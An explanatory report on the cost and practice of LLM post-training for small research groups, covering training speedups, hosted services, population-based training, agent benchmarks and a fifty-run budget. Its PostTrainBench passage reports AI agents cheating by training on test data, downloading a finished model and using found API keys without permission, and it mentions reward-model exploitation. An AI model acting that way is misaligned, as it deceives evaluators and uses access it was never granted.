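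### Shared code and faster runs

Singhal's team needed only two workstations partly because it used the TRL library, public SFT models and public preference data, which left only the reward models and policies to train. A group that reuses such parts also inherits their default settings, and the earlier reproductions show why it should check them.

The right software settings can make training much faster on the same hardware. Khandelwal and colleagues benchmarked ways to speed up pretraining without changing the training recipe, such as compiling the model and splitting its stored values among GPUs. The best combination was 4.3 times as fast as the default on average. On four A100s, it cut the time to train a 1-billion-parameter model from 41 days to 18. It was 2.3 times as fast as the median combination, so turning on a few options at random gives up much of the benefit. These experiments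 did not involve RLHF, though SFT and reward-model training use the same kind of computation.

PPO and GRPO are also slowed by generation, because the policy has to produce its answers token by token. If generation takes 80% of a run and a specialized generator such as vLLM does it five times as fast, the whole run takes 36% of the original time. But the generator is a second program whose probabilities may differ from the trainer's, which risks the collapse described earlier.

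Hosted training services remove the hardware problem. Thinking Machines Lab launched one, Tinker, in October 2025. The researcher's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends requests to the company's GPUs, which compute gradients on a batch, update the weights, generate text or save the model. Because the researcher still writes the training loop, they can change the loss, the reward or the data, which a service that only accepts a file of examples would not allow. At launch, Tinker supported only LoRA training on a fixed list of open models.

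For a group that trains for a few weeks a year, a managed service can make better sense than a machine that stands idle. It is poorly suited to studying numerical mismatches or comparing LoRA with full training, because that work needs control over the layers that the service manages. A later change to the service could make a result hard to repeat. Using the service also requires a cloud budget, which most of the academics surveyed in 2024 didn't have.

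### Automating the search

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) combines the hyperparameter search with the training. Eight copies of a model train in parallel with slightly different settings. The method periodically scores each copy on a validation set and compares its score with the scores the others had after the same amount of computing. If a copy is in the bottom quarter and lags the leader by a moderate margin, the method randomly alters its settings. If the margin is larger, the method first gives it the weights and some of the settings of a stronger copy, then alters its settings.

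This method beat eight independent runs with the same total compute on all four test suites, which covered puzzles, mathematics and tool use. Another test, of more interest to a newcomer, started from deliberately poor settings. The independent runs improved at first and then lost their gains, while the population kept improving. But for the main experiments, the researchers had tuned the starting settings by hand over a series of trial runs, so those results don't show that the method makes manual tuning unnecessary.

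The method also requires a lot of compute. Each copy trained for 66 to 90 hours on four B200s, GPUs much faster than A100s, for a total of 2,100 to 2,900 GPU-hours per population. The copies can in principle run at different times, but a group with four GPUs would need about three weeks to complete 2,100 GPU-hours, even if its GPUs were as fast as B200s.

All the rewards in these experiments were checkable. With a learned reward model, selecting by reward would spread the copy that had best exploited the model's flaws, and it would have favoured the two failed 1-billion-parameter summarisers for the same reason. RLHF would therefore need an independent judge at every round of selection, and the fees would add up. The copies also share weights, so eight of them count as one run when a researcher estimates the variation between seeds.

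AI agents can take over more of the work, including the choice of data and method. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one H100. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the models have 1 to 4 billion parameters, the agent gets no starter code or human help, and the final score is an average over four models and seven tests. In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models. On one function-calling test, an agent based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 89% with Gemma-3-4B, better than Google's own version.

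Those scores are nine months old, and agents improve quickly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several later systems that score higher by organising the agent's work. For example, DataMaster keeps a tree of the data preparations it has tried, and AutoTrainess separates planning, training and evaluation into fixed steps. Both add some of the record-keeping that a careful research group would do anyway.

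An agent that writes the code and reads the curves saves researchers' time, which may be scarcer than GPUs. Each training run still costs money, so the agent reduces the bill only if it chooses better runs. The benchmark also lets agents choose their training method, and a high score can come from good SFT data alone, so it is weak evidence that agents can tune PPO. Some agents in the March tests cheated. They trained on the test set, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or found API keys and used them without permission. A group that delegates its tuning should keep the final test data where the agent can't reach it, and should read the code behind any surprisingly good result.

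### Frontier recipes and small studies

In the Cornell talk of November 2026, Lambert argued that the scale of complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly making it less accessible, as had happened to pretraining by early 2023. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning took 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 and will take 55% in the last quarter of 2026, while pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%. Lambert (2026) adds in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* that post-training went from a fairly lightweight process to the main source of progress in 18 months.

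Much of the growth comes from longer tasks. In a day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at an instruction-following prompt took two minutes and one turn, while the median software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Many tasks without checkable answers also need another language model to grade the attempts. A university group can't train agents at this scale, and Lambert, who now runs a non-profit for open post-training, thinks solving the problem will take a lot of money and commitment.

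The cost of answering a question about careers has not risen in the same way. Single-turn preference training is among the cheapest items on Microsoft's list, and the hardware in the median language-processing paper is far faster than it was in 2020. A fixed experiment, such as PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with public data, has probably never been cheaper to run. *A Long Way to Go* is a good example of what such experiments can achieve. It used two GPUs per run and cast doubt on the standard evidence for progress in RLHF.

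Citations offer some support for this view. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most powerful hardware accounted for 84% to 90% of reported computing capacity but only 27% to 32% of citations. After they adjusted for year, venue and topic, a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations. Computing power may still matter, because researchers choose questions to suit their hardware, and the data leave out studies that groups could not afford.

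The two positions are compatible, because Lambert is talking about complete recipes and the counter-argument is about single questions. Both raise the issue of whether small experiments predict the results of large ones. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the best DPO settings often didn't carry over even from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. A finding about a mechanism, such as a reward model that favours length, seems more likely to hold in larger models than a finding about the best β, though a group would still have to test it at a second size. Lambert's list of neglected questions includes two that groups with few GPUs could study: how to shape a model's character and how to design experiments whose results scale.

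### Fifty runs

Four GPUs provide about 1,500 GPU-hours in 16 days, enough for 50 runs if each takes as many GPU-hours as Singhal's team reported. A group testing whether a new way of training the reward model improves on the standard one could divide the runs like this.

| Purpose | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reproduce a documented recipe with two seeds | 2 |
| Try twelve random settings for each of the two methods | 24 |
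| Repeat the best setting of each method with eight new seeds | 16 |
| Replace failed runs and check a second base model | 8 |

Twelve random settings have a 93% chance of including one from the best fifth. Giving both methods twelve tries removes the most common unfairness in such papers, as long as the search covers the settings that matter for each. The final comparison uses new seeds so that a lucky run in the search doesn't count twice. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, eight runs of each method will usually detect a true difference of 3 points. If the search left only enough budget for one run of each, the true difference would have to be about 8 points to be detected as reliably.

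The choice of task can save more of the budget than any of this, because answer length strongly affects training time. Short summaries or dialogue turns allow more runs than essays do. Using a smaller model also helps. Full PPO training needs 36 bytes per parameter, so a 1-billion-parameter model fits on a single A6000. However, half of the 1-billion-parameter PPO runs by Huang and colleagues failed, so a group using a model that small may end up studying failures its readers will never encounter. At 2.8 billion parameters, where their runs were more reliable, PPO needs about 100 GB and fits on four A6000s without LoRA.

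Eight spare runs may not be enough for an ambitious change. Singhal and colleagues tried four ways of limiting length during PPO on each of three datasets, and in 4 of the 12 cases the reward did not rise. They marked these failures in their results table. If they had omitted the failures, a reader might have thought a length penalty was safe, although it worked on only one dataset.

A paper can report each failed run in a line or two that gives the settings, the seed and the step at which the run broke. It should also give the total number of runs and GPU-hours, including the hyperparameter search, so that readers can judge how much of the best result may be due to luck and how much compute a repetition would need. With LoRA, a group could also publish the final policies from all 50 runs. An adapter with 40 million parameters takes 80 MB, so all 50 would take 4 GB, less than a third of the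 size of one full copy of the model.
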